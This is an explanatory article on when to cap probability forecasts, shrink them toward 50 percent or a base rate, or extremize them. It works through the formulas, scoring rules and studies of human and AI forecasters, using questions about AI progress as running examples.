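# When forecasts about AI should be shrunk toward or pushed away from 50 percent

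## What do capping, shrinking and extremizing do to a probability?

People often adjust a probability forecast because they suspect it is too close to 0 or 100 percent, or too close to 50 percent. Capping moves any forecast outside fixed limits, such as 5 and 95 percent, to the nearest limit and leaves the rest unchanged. Shrinking moves every forecast part of the way toward a target, either 50 percent or the base rate, which is the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened. Extremizing moves every forecast away from such a target, usually 50 percent, and closer to 0 or 100 percent. Common advice against overconfidence favours capping and shrinking, but research on forecasting tournaments often favours extremizing, at least for averages of many people's forecasts, which tend to be too close to 50 percent.

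According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 saw a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each adjust this forecast. Anna caps all her probabilities between 10 and 90 percent, so she raises it to 10 percent. Ben thinks forecasters are generally overconfident, so he shrinks it toward 50 percent, and his formula gives 18.7 percent. Carla suspects that the 5 percent is an average of many cautious guesses, so she extremizes it, which means moving it away from 50 percent. She gets 0.6 percent, about a thirtieth of Ben's figure.

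AI did solve one of the problems that September, the one on the equations that describe how fluids flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). The result looks bad for Carla, but a single outcome is little evidence of whose habit is better, because events with a true chance of 5 percent happen one time in twenty.

### Odds and log-odds

Ben and Carla both work with odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so the odds are 1 at 50 percent, 4 at 80 percent and 99 at 99 percent. Log-odds, written logit(p), are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are −1.39 at 20 percent, 0 at 50 percent, 1.39 at 80 percent and 4.60 at 99 percent. Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

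The log-odds scale has no upper or lower limit, so stretching a forecast by any amount still gives a valid probability. The same strength of evidence also moves any forecast the same distance on this scale. For example, a clue that is four times as likely to appear if the event is coming as if it is not multiplies the odds by 4. That takes a forecast from 50 to 80 percent, or from 99 to about 99.75 percent. These changes are the same size in log-odds, though the second is much smaller in percentage points.

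### The formulas

A cap with lower limit t replaces p with

max(t, min(p, 1 − t)).

With t = 0.05, a forecast of 80 percent stays where it is and 99 percent becomes 95.

Scaling multiplies the log-odds by a number d, the extremizing factor:

logit(new p) = d × logit(p).

Values of d above 1 extremize a probability, pushing it away from 50 percent, and values below 1 shrink it toward 50 percent. Equivalently, the rule raises the odds to the power d. A probability of 80 percent has odds of 4. Ben's d of 0.5 takes the square root, which gives odds of 2, or 66.7 percent. Carla's d of 1.73 gives odds of about 11, or 91.7 percent.

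To scale around a base rate b instead of 50 percent, one stretches or compresses the distance from b:

logit(new p) = logit(b) + d × (logit(p) − logit(b)).

If b is 50 percent, logit(b) is 0 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. For any other b, the two formulas can give very different results, as the last two rows of the table show.

| Adjustment | 80 percent becomes | 99 percent becomes |
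|---|---|---|
| Cap at 5 and 95 percent | 80 | 95 |
| Extremizing away from 50 percent, d = 1.73 | 91.7 | 99.97 |
| Shrinking toward 50 percent, d = 0.5 | 66.7 | 90.9 |
| Extremizing away from a base rate of 10 percent, d = 1.73 | 98.2 | 99.99 |
| Shrinking toward a base rate of 10 percent, d = 0.5 | 40 | 76.8 |

A cap at 95 percent loses information because forecasts of 96 and 99.9 percent both become 95. Scaling keeps the forecasts in order from least to most likely, and anyone who knows d can undo it exactly.

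Platt scaling generalizes these log-odds formulas to any straight line, logit(new p) = a × logit(p) + c, with slope a and intercept c. Scaling around a base rate b is the case where a = d and c = (1 − d) × logit(b). An analyst can choose a and c in advance or fit them to past outcomes. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, a 2026 paper on an AI forecasting system, fits them, and in one version gives each source of questions its own intercept. The paper's model tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic statistics.

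Carla's 1.73 is the square root of 3, a factor that comes from a different problem. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) asked how far to move an average of several experts' estimates away from a known starting value, such as the historical rate of GDP growth. They looked for the factor with the best worst-case guarantee, assuming that each additional expert adds less new information than the last. As the number of experts grows, their factor approaches √3. The proof is about estimates of quantities and their distance from a known starting value, but *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another AI forecasting system, applies the number to log-odds around 50 percent, which the proof doesn't cover. The theorem therefore makes 1.73 reasonable to try, but only a track record can show whether it works.

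### Calibration, and telling events from non-events

Forecasters are calibrated if events happen as often as they say. When a calibrated forecaster gives events an 80 percent chance, about 80 in 100 of them happen. If 92 in 100 happen and the base rate is near 50 percent, the forecaster is underconfident, and Carla's formula would roughly correct the forecast. If only 67 in 100 happen, the forecaster is overconfident, and Ben's formula would roughly correct it.

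A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative, though. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope, with a separate question about each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1 percent is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who will win. A second forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5 percent to everyone else. One of the five wins, so events given a 10 percent chance happened 20 percent of the time, and the second forecaster's calibration looks worse. This is partly because the group is so small: with five cardinals and one winner, the observed share could only have been 0 or 20 percent. The second forecast is still more useful, because it gave the eventual winner a 10 percent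 chance instead of 1 percent.

The second forecaster has some ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe forecasts that only repeat the historical record as calibrated by construction but often not sharp, meaning that they do not concentrate probability on particular outcomes. A useful forecaster departs from the base rate with good reason.

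### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

The score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) scored ten real forecasts of rain. It rained on three of the ten occasions. His original version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice the modern ones. On the modern scale, the forecasts scored 0.095. A constant forecast of 30 percent, the best possible without distinguishing between occasions, would have scored 0.21.

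The log score, for which lower is better here, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. At 80 percent it is 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. The log score rises much faster than the Brier score when an extreme forecast is wrong. If the event does not happen, going from 80 to 99 percent raises the Brier score from 0.64 to 0.98 and the log score from 1.61 to 4.61. At 100 percent the Brier score would be 1 and the log score infinite. Cromwell's rule is statisticians' name for the advice never to state exactly 0 or 100 percent. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay 2025) traces it to Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Scottish army to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

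On the Millennium forecast, the unadjusted 5 percent has a Brier score of 0.90, compared with 0.81 for Anna, 0.66 for Ben and 0.99 for Carla. The log scores are further apart: 3.00 for the unadjusted forecast, 2.30 for Anna, 1.68 for Ben and 5.11 for Carla.

Over many questions the average Brier score splits into parts, as MacKay explains. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, and the average equals

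f(1 − f) + miscalibration − separation.

Here f is the overall share of events that happened. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability in each group and the share that happened in that group. Separation is the average squared gap between each group's share and f, so it measures how well the forecaster sorted events from non-events. In the conclave, f(1 − f) is 0.0099. The forecaster who gives everyone 1 percent scores 0.0099, because miscalibration and separation are both zero. For the forecaster with five favourites, miscalibration adds 0.0005 and separation subtracts 0.0019, for a total of 0.0085.

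Stretching or compressing log-odds can reduce miscalibration while barely changing how well forecasts separate events from non-events. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, a 2026 paper, shows this in seven language models. The researchers fitted Platt scaling to half of each model's forecasts and applied it to the other half. For the four models without special training, Brier scores fell by 0.077 to 0.102, a large improvement. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen event got a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event, changed by at most 0.003 in any of the seven models.

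### Why honesty pays

Both scores are strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe, and only by stating it. For the Brier score the algebra is short. Someone who believes p and states q expects to score

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if q equals p. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80 percent expects a score of 0.160 if they report 80 percent, 0.174 if they report 91.7 percent and 0.178 if they report 66.7 percent.

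Many natural-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome rather than its square, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.2 by saying 100 percent and 0.32 by reporting their true belief. Prizes can also undermine a score that passes the test. MacKay points out that if only the winner of a tournament gets a reward, players in second or third place do better to exaggerate and hope for luck.

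An honest forecast gives the best expected score according to the forecaster's own beliefs, but someone else may know better and have reason to adjust it. For example, an editor who has seen a forecaster's last 500 predictions may know that events given an 80 percent chance happen 92 percent of the time. Moving a forecast from 80 to 91.7 percent improves the expected Brier score if the true frequency in such cases is above about 86 percent, and worsens it if the frequency is lower.

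The same formula can therefore improve one set of forecasts and worsen another. *AIA Forecaster* reports that scaling with d = √3 improved the average Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 on 498 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a 2026 paper, the same factor worsened the score of the paper's own averages of language-model forecasts from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

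### Fifty percent is a poor stand-in for ignorance

Someone who knows nothing should start at 50 percent on some questions but not all. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Before any flips, the chance of heads is one half, because nothing favours heads over tails.

Most questions lack that symmetry. Someone who knows nothing about church politics should not give each of 100 cardinals a 50 percent chance of becoming pope. Ben's gentler method also fails here. Shrinking toward 50 percent with d = 0.5 turns each cardinal's 1 percent chance into 9.1 percent, so the chances add up to about 910 percent instead of 100. Questions with several deadlines cause a similar problem. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a panel for the probability that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium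 Problem by 2027, by 2030 and by 2040, a question it discusses in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Someone who answered 50 percent to all three out of ignorance would imply that if it had not happened by 2027, it would not happen by 2040 either.

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) defines extremizing as moving a forecast away from the base rate. Its example is rain in Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10 percent of days. A 40 percent forecast there is more extreme than a 30 percent forecast because it is farther from 10 percent, even though it is closer to 50.

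Shrinking the 30 percent forecast toward 50 percent with d = 0.5 raises it to 39.6 percent, while shrinking it toward the base rate lowers it to 17.9 percent. Extremizing it away from 50 percent with d = 1.73 lowers it to 18.7 percent, close to the result of shrinking toward the base rate, and extremizing it away from the base rate raises it to 53.5 percent. Whenever a forecast lies between the base rate and 50 percent, the choice of reference point determines whether each adjustment raises or lowers it. Outside that range, the choice affects only how far the forecast moves.

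Some forecasting systems already shrink toward a target other than 50 percent. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) built one in which several language-model agents read different documents, exchange arguments and average their forecasts. A final step shrinks the average toward 30 percent, on the probability scale rather than in log-odds. Averages above 30 move half of the way there, and averages below 30 move a fifth of the way. An average of 40 percent therefore becomes 35, which is further from 50. They chose these values using the outcomes of one of their two sets of test questions, so only the other set is a fair test of them.

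The choice of which probability to extremize away from can matter about as much as the decision to extremize. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, compared methods on 899 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A plain average of log-odds, with more weight on recent forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.116. Extremizing it away from 50 percent improved the score to 0.111, and extremizing it away from 36 percent, the share of those questions that resolved yes, improved it to 0.106. Sevilla notes that this last result makes the method look better than it would in practice, since nobody knew the 36 percent until the questions had resolved.

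A base rate may be hard to find for a question about AI. Before 2026 mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Problems, which FRI's interviewer remarked was not much to go on. The prizes date from 2000, so a crude base rate would be one solution in about 26 years, or 4 percent a year. If Carla extremizes the 5 percent forecast away from that base rate, with the same factor of 1.73, she gets 5.9 percent instead of 0.6 percent.

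## What does a cap cost, and when does it pay?

A cap at 5 and 95 percent changes only forecasts below 5 percent or above 95 percent, so its value depends on how often those forecasts turn out wrong.

### The break-even point

Suppose Anna loosens her limits to 5 and 95 percent and then forecasts an event that she thinks has a 1 percent chance. The cap raises her forecast to 5 percent. If the event doesn't happen, her Brier score worsens by 0.0024, from 0.0001 to 0.0025. If it does happen, her score improves by 0.0776, from 0.9801 to 0.9025. One such gain offsets about 32 of the losses, so the cap breaks even if such events happen 3 percent of the time.

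In general, a lower limit t that replaces a forecast p improves the expected Brier score if the true frequency f is closer to t than to p, that is, if

f > (p + t)/2.

For the log score the condition is

f > ln((1 − p)/(1 − t)) / (logit(t) − logit(p)).

With p at 1 percent and t at 5 percent, the threshold is about 2.5 percent. This is lower than for the Brier score because the log score penalizes surprises more heavily. Upper limits work the same way, except that p is the chance that the event does not happen.

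If Anna's 1 percent was right, the cap costs her (t − p)², or 0.0016, in expected Brier score. The expected cost in log score is

p ln(p/t) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − t)),

or about 0.025. If the right number was 5 percent all along, the cap gains her 0.0016 in Brier score and 0.041 in log score. The table gives the same figures for other forecasts under a 5 percent floor.

| Stated forecast | Break-even frequency, Brier score | Break-even frequency, log score | Brier cost if the forecast was right | Log cost if the forecast was right |
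|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 2.55 percent | 1.3 percent | 0.0024 | 0.046 |
| 1 percent | 3.0 percent | 2.5 percent | 0.0016 | 0.025 |
| 2 percent | 3.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 0.0009 | 0.012 |
| 4 percent | 4.5 percent | 4.5 percent | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

A cap can improve the log score while worsening the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1 percent chance to events that happen 2 percent of the time. These forecasts are too low by a factor of 20, and raising them to a 5 percent floor improves the log score. But it makes the Brier score slightly worse, because 5 percent is further from 2 percent than 0.1 percent is.

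A cap replaces a group of forecasts with one number. Under either score, the best single number for a group is the share of its events that happen. A 5 percent floor is therefore best only if the events a forecaster puts below 5 percent happen about 5 percent of the time. If they happen 2 percent of the time, a lower floor would score better.

A 5 percent cap is too weak for a badly overconfident forecaster. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked several language models whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 percent for 85 percent of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from forecasting the base rate for every trial. A wrong answer at 0 or 100 percent has a Brier score of 1, which a 5 percent cap lowers to 0.9025. That 9.75 percent reduction is the largest the cap can give any forecast, so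 it could not have brought DeepSeek's score below 0.20. Platt scaling, fitted to outcomes, brought it to 0.148. A cap helps much more under the log score, where a single wrong answer at 0 or 100 percent makes the average infinite.

### Cromwell's rule supports only a tiny limit

The oldest argument for limits is Cromwell's rule, which excludes only probabilities of exactly 0 and 100 percent. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule and exempted statements that are logically true or false. The rule is needed because evidence multiplies the odds, so odds that start at zero stay at zero whatever the evidence. In Lindley's example, someone who gives no chance to the moon being made of green cheese would still have to give it none after astronauts came back with samples of cheese.

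Lindley thought a probability of one in a million was enough for the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. Evidence that is a million times more likely if the idea is true than if it is false would raise that probability to about 50 percent. So Cromwell's rule is a good reason to avoid forecasts of 0, but it doesn't support a floor as high as 5 percent.

A high floor can interfere with learning if the forecaster applies it to the working belief as well as to the published number. Suppose the evidence supports 0.1 percent, and the forecaster then finds a clue that is 20 times more likely if the event is coming than if it isn't. The probability should rise to about 2 percent, but a forecaster who had rounded the belief up to 5 percent would end up at about 51 percent. Anyone who uses a cap should keep the uncapped figure and update that.

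### The chance that the argument is wrong

A better reason for substantial limits is that the reasoning behind a forecast may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were concerned with scientific reports that put the chance of some catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. Such a report gives the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The probability that a reader wants is

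P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In their example, the argument has only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. The second term is the product of these two chances, one in a million. That is a thousand times larger than the report's own figure, so it makes up nearly all of the total probability.

The first term can't be negative, so the probability of the event is at least the second term, which is the probability that the argument is wrong multiplied by the probability of the event if it is. A floor of 5 percent requires something like a 10 percent chance that the argument is wrong and a 50 percent chance of the event in that case. Ord and colleagues collected some error rates from science and medicine. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between 0.1 and 1 percent would face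 retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff got drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors, though mostly in rounding and transcription.

If an argument has a 1 percent chance of failing, even falling back to 50 percent when it fails gives a floor of only 0.5 percent. Forecasts of politics or technology probably rest on weaker arguments than published calculations do, so they should have a higher floor. But none of these error rates comes from forecasting, so a forecaster would have to estimate the rate from a track record.

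The formula also doesn't produce a cap. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model behind a forecast is useless, and would otherwise give the event a 20 percent chance without the model. A model output of 0.1 percent then becomes 2.1 percent, 80 percent becomes 74, and 99 percent becomes 91. This shrinks forecasts toward a base rate of 20 percent, on the probability scale. No forecast can fall below 2 percent or rise above 92, but these limits aren't symmetric around 50 percent, they depend on the question, and the formula also changes the forecasts between them.

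One objection to the argument is that uncertainty could lower a probability as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but point out that when the report's figure is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. The same holds in reverse for figures near 100 percent. Another objection is that small error rates hardly change a forecast in the middle of the scale. In their example, a forecast of 10 percent becomes 10.001 percent.

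A second independent argument can lower the floor, even if the other objection is right that some chance of error always keeps it above zero. If two independent arguments both imply that the event is very unlikely and each has a 10 percent chance of failing, both fail 1 percent of the time. With the same 20 percent fallback, the floor drops from 2 percent to 0.2 percent.

The correction also makes sense only for a number that leaves out the chance of error, such as the output of a model or calculation. If someone says 1 percent after thinking about how their reasoning might fail, that number already includes the chance of error, and raising it to a floor would count that chance twice.

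### When questions resolve wrongly

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can still lose points if a tournament's organizers settle questions incorrectly. Paleka and colleagues prove that "clamping", their word for capping, can improve that forecaster's log score in this situation.

They imagine a long series of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. Each question has the same chance e of resolving the wrong way, whether the true answer is yes or no. A question with true probability p then resolves yes with probability

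p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

A forecaster who reports p has an average log score of 1/2 + e. If the same forecaster caps every report at t and 1 − t, the average becomes

1/2 + e − t(1 + 2e) − ln(1 − t).

Raising t from zero improves the score at first, because the cap limits the damage when a question near 0 or 100 percent resolves wrongly. Past some point the cap throws away more than it saves. The turning point is where 1/(1 − t) equals 1 + 2e, so the best limit is

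t = 2e/(1 + 2e),

and the improvement over no cap is 2e − ln(1 + 2e), or roughly 2e² for small e.

The rule about groups gives the same limit more quickly. If the questions are evenly spread, those below t have an average true probability of t/2, so they resolve yes at a rate of e + (1 − 2e)t/2. Setting this rate equal to t gives t = 2e/(1 + 2e) again. The derivation doesn't depend on the log score, so the same limit is also best for the Brier score.

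If 2 percent of questions resolve wrongly, the best limit is about 3.8 percent. Using it improves the average log score from 0.5200 to 0.5192 and the Brier score by about 0.00002.

The same forecaster could do better without a cap by reporting the probability that the question resolves yes, which is e + (1 − 2e)p, where p is the true probability and e is the error rate. At a 2 percent error rate, this brings the log score to 0.5186, nearly twice the improvement from the cap. Every forecast moves 4 percent of its distance toward 50 percent, so a true probability of 0.1 percent becomes 2.1, 3 percent becomes 4.9, and 80 percent becomes 78.8. The cap turns both 0.1 and 3 percent into 3.8.

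The gain is small partly because very few of the imagined questions are near 0 or 100 percent. Paleka and colleagues spread the questions evenly to answer the objection that extreme ones are rare, and the proof shows that a cap helps even then. Resolution errors matter far more if extreme questions are common. If every question had a true probability of 0.1 percent and 2 percent of them resolved wrongly, raising every forecast to 2.1 percent would improve the log score by 0.044. A floor of 5 percent would give about three quarters of that improvement, but it would make the Brier score worse.

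Another objection is that questions with probabilities near 0 or 100 percent may be resolved wrongly less often, because the answer is usually obvious. The proof doesn't address this, since it relies on a single error rate for all questions. It also relies on errors being equally common in both directions. If the people resolving questions sometimes miss an event that happened but never record one that didn't, their errors are a reason for an upper limit on forecasts but not a lower one.

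Paleka and colleagues cite one automated system that resolved 1 to 5 percent of its questions wrongly, and several mistaken or controversial resolutions on Polymarket. In their model, error rates of 1 and 5 percent imply best caps of 2.0 and 9.1 percent, so a 5 percent cap is within the range. But someone using the forecast to make a decision usually cares whether the event will happen, and adjusting for resolution errors makes the forecast worse for that purpose.

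### Limits that forecasting systems use

The AI forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* limits the probabilities it submits to between 2 and 98 percent. If it runs out of time or steps before submitting, the system uses its latest estimate, limited to between 5 and 95 percent. It seems reasonable to trust an unfinished estimate less, but the paper's main comparisons don't test these limits. They vary the agent's memory and how it combines repeated attempts.

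The paper's data suggest that the limits would worsen scores on two types of question. One asks whether violent events in a country will jump to more than ten times their recent average, and the other asks whether someone will have developed a vaccine for a particular disease by a given date. In past data, the share of yes answers was 0.00 for both types, and the paper calls a forecast of 0 "nearly optimal". If none of these events happens, a 2 percent floor worsens the Brier score by 0.0004 per question and the log score by 0.02. A 5 percent floor worsens them by 0.0025 and 0.05.

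*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, by Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting company Mantic, capped forecasts at 5 and 95 percent. The paper studied which language models to combine on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. They say the cap matches the one in their forecasting pipeline and is needed to keep the log score finite. Limits of 0.1 and 99.9 percent would also have kept it finite. They also tried a stricter cap and no cap, and report that the results were "qualitatively unchanged" apart from a small constant shift in the average score. The score must therefore have been finite on these questions even without the cap.

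That check shows that the comparison between combinations of models doesn't depend on the cap, but readers can't tell whether the cap made the forecasts better, because the paper doesn't report which way the average moved. On the paper's scale, a forecast of 50 percent scores 0 points and perfect foresight scores 100. A forecast of 95 percent for something that happens scores 92.6, so the cap lowers the score by up to 7.4 points on a question that a forecaster gets right. By comparison, the model that contributed most to the paper's best combination added about 1.7 points on average.

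Forecasting sites set much looser limits. Metaculus accepts probabilities from 0.1 to 99.9 percent, which allows a log score as bad as 6.9 on a single question, compared with 3.0 under a 5 percent cap. For questions about a quantity, such as a date or a price, forecasters submit a probability curve, and Metaculus adds a thin uniform layer to it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says the layer is meant to prevent extreme log scores. This is closer to the correction for a flawed argument than to a cap, since it shifts the whole forecast slightly toward ignorance.

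### What forecasters lose by rounding

The largest body of evidence on lost precision comes from a study of rounding, which resembles capping at the ends of the scale. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics. The forecasters took part in the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Intelligence analysts often use phrases such as "very likely" instead of numbers, and the researchers wanted to know how much accuracy this loses. They divided the probability scale into categories, moved each forecast to the middle of its category, and compared the scores before and after.

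Rounding forecasts into seven equal categories made the average Brier score 1.9 percent worse for all forecasters together and 40 percent worse for the superforecasters, the top 2 percent of performers each year. The results for the two end categories are the most relevant to a cap, because rounding turned every forecast from 0 to 14 percent into about 7 percent and every forecast from 86 to 100 percent into about 93 percent.

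| Change in score from rounding the end categories | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters, Brier score | 3.4 percent worse | 0.5 percent better |
| All forecasters, log score | 1.1 percent better | 7.5 percent better |
| Superforecasters, Brier score | 86 percent worse | 32 percent worse |
| Superforecasters, log score | 70 percent worse | 55 percent worse |

For the superforecasters, the difference between 1 percent and 7 percent was informative. For forecasters as a whole, the most extreme forecasts were about as likely to hurt as to help, and rounding them to less extreme values improved log scores. About 19 percent of all forecasts were exactly 0 or 100 percent, and Friedman and colleagues changed these to 1 and 99 percent so that they could calculate log scores. Rounding therefore helped even after a 1 percent cap had been applied, which suggests that the cap was still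 too loose for the average participant.

The percentages for superforecasters look large partly because their scores were already so good. A forecast of 1 percent for something that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.0001. Moving the forecast to 7 percent makes the score about fifty times worse but adds only about 0.005 to it.

Rounding also differs from capping because it lowers a forecast of 13 percent to 7, and a floor never lowers a forecast. The average forecast in the study came 76 days before its question closed, so the superforecasters' skill with small probabilities may not carry over to questions about AI that close in five or ten years.

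### A floor on thirty outcomes

A cap that is harmless on one question can make the probabilities on a set of related questions add up to more than 100 percent. Suppose 30 companies are competing to have the top-ranked AI model at the end of the year, and exactly one will. A forecaster gives the favourite 71 percent and each of the others 1 percent, for a total of 100 percent. Raising the 29 outsiders to a 5 percent floor brings the total to 216 percent. Even if the forecaster had no favourite and gave each company 3.3 percent, the floor would bring the total to 150 percent.

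Someone who believed the capped probabilities would consider $2.16 a fair price for 30 tickets, one on each company, where the winning ticket pays $1 and the rest pay nothing. If they bought the tickets at that price, they would lose $1.16 whichever company won.

Dividing every number by 2.16 restores the total to 100 percent, but it cuts the favourite from 71 percent to 33 percent and leaves each outsider at 2.3 percent. If the original forecast was right, this worsens the expected log score by 0.30, about twelve times as much as raising a single forecast from 1 to 5 percent does.

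*Metaculus introduces multiple choice questions* explains that the probabilities of a question's exclusive options must add up to 100 percent. A sensible floor therefore has to get lower as the number of options grows. For quantities with a fixed list of possible values, Metaculus uses a minimum of 0.01 divided by the number of values. With 30 values, the minimum is about 0.03 percent each, or 1 percent in total.

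A floor also causes the same problem with deadlines as answering 50 percent to every question. A 5 percent floor raises both a 1 percent chance by 2027 and a 4 percent chance by 2030 to 5 percent, which implies no chance that the event happens between those deadlines.

Forecasts from language models often conflict like this before anyone applies a cap. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* asked a system built on GPT-5.1 about sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and found that its probabilities often failed to add up to 100 percent. The researchers trained a second model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and reconcile them. This reduced the errors in the totals by 90 percent and improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set, without looking at the reasoning, improved the score by only 2.8 percent. The researchers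 argue that conflicting forecasts are of little use to decision-makers, who can't tell which to act on. Capping the forecasts after reconciling them could make them conflict again.

### Rare and costly events

Average scores give little weight to small probabilities. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses has a Brier score of about 0.125. A second forecaster knows only the base rate for the rare events but has enough skill on the coin tosses to score 0.15 on them instead of 0.25. This forecaster's overall score is about 0.10, which looks clearly better.

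Accurate forecasts of rare disasters may be worth far more to someone deciding whether to guard against them than the Brier score suggests. Suppose a company can pay $1 million for a safeguard that would certainly prevent a $100 million loss. If the chance of the loss is 0.1 percent, the safeguard saves $100,000 on average and isn't worth buying. If forecasts can't go below 5 percent, the safeguard appears to save $5 million, so the company buys it and wastes $900,000 on average. The same forecasting error worsens the Brier score by an average of 0.0024.

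The upper limit can hide danger in a similar way. If one safety system has a 96 percent chance of working and another has a 99.9 percent chance, the first is 40 times as likely to fail, but a 95 percent cap makes them look equally good.

How much precision is worth having depends on the stakes. Ord and colleagues note that an additional one in a million chance of a billion deaths (1,000 expected deaths) deserves attention, while the same additional chance of a house fire does not. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that a small probability is enough to justify concern when the possible harm is very large. It considers the objection that this principle would prohibit almost anything that someone claimed could cause enough harm, and answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

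That answer depends on telling tiny probabilities from larger ones, and a 5 percent floor removes the difference. A far-fetched catastrophe with a one in a million chance would get the same 5 percent as a serious risk, and with enough at stake it would justify the same precautions. A forecaster who wants to limit the log score's penalty can submit the capped number for scoring and give the decision-maker the uncapped one.

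## Should one person's forecast be shrunk, and toward what?

A cap at 5 and 95 percent doesn't change a forecast of 90 percent, but that forecast may also be too extreme. People's judgments contain noise, which is variation unrelated to whether the event will happen. Someone might say 70 percent before lunch and 85 percent after it, on the same evidence. Noise tends to push a single forecast too far from the base rate, so the natural correction is to shrink it toward the base rate, which can mean moving it away from 50 percent.

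### Why noise makes forecasts too extreme

Suppose the evidence supports 80 percent on half of a forecaster's questions and 20 percent on the other half, so the right odds are 4 or 1/4. The forecaster misreads the evidence and, on each question, is equally likely to multiply or divide the right odds by 4. On the 80 percent questions they say 94 percent (odds of 16) or 50 percent (odds of 1). On the 20 percent questions they say 6 or 50 percent.

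The errors raise forecasts as often as they lower them, but every forecast of 94 percent comes from a question where the error raised the forecast. Events forecast at 94 percent therefore happen only 80 percent of the time.

In general, the distance between the stated log-odds and the log-odds of the base rate is signal plus noise, where the signal is the distance that the evidence justifies. If the two are independent and follow bell curves, the best estimate of the signal is the stated distance multiplied by

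signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance),

where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. This share is the d in the formula for shrinking toward a base rate, and any noise makes it less than 1. In the example the signal and the noise vary equally, so the share is one half. Halving the log-odds takes 94 percent back to 80 and leaves 50 percent at 50, which is right in both cases.

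The base rate in that example was 50 percent. Suppose instead that it is 10 percent, and a forecaster whose share is also one half says 50 percent. The base rate has odds of 1/9 and the forecast has odds of 1. Their midpoint in log-odds is odds of 1/3, or 25 percent. Ben, who shrinks everything toward 50 percent, would leave this forecast at 50 percent.

Asking someone the same questions twice gives a rough estimate of the share of variance in their log-odds that is signal. If they have forgotten their first answers, the estimate is the correlation between the two sets of log-odds. It is probably too high, because it counts mistakes they make both times as signal.

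### Overconfident and underconfident at once

Noise can also make the same forecasts look overconfident or underconfident, depending on how a researcher groups them. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used this to explain a conflict between two lines of research. Studies that grouped answers by the correct probability had found people too cautious, while studies that grouped them by the probability people gave, then counted how often they were right, had found people overconfident.

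The forecaster above shows both patterns. Events given 94 percent happen 80 percent of the time, which is overconfidence. But if we group the forecasts by the probability the evidence supports instead of the probability stated, the questions that deserve 80 percent get an average forecast of 72 percent, halfway between 94 and 50, which looks like underconfidence.

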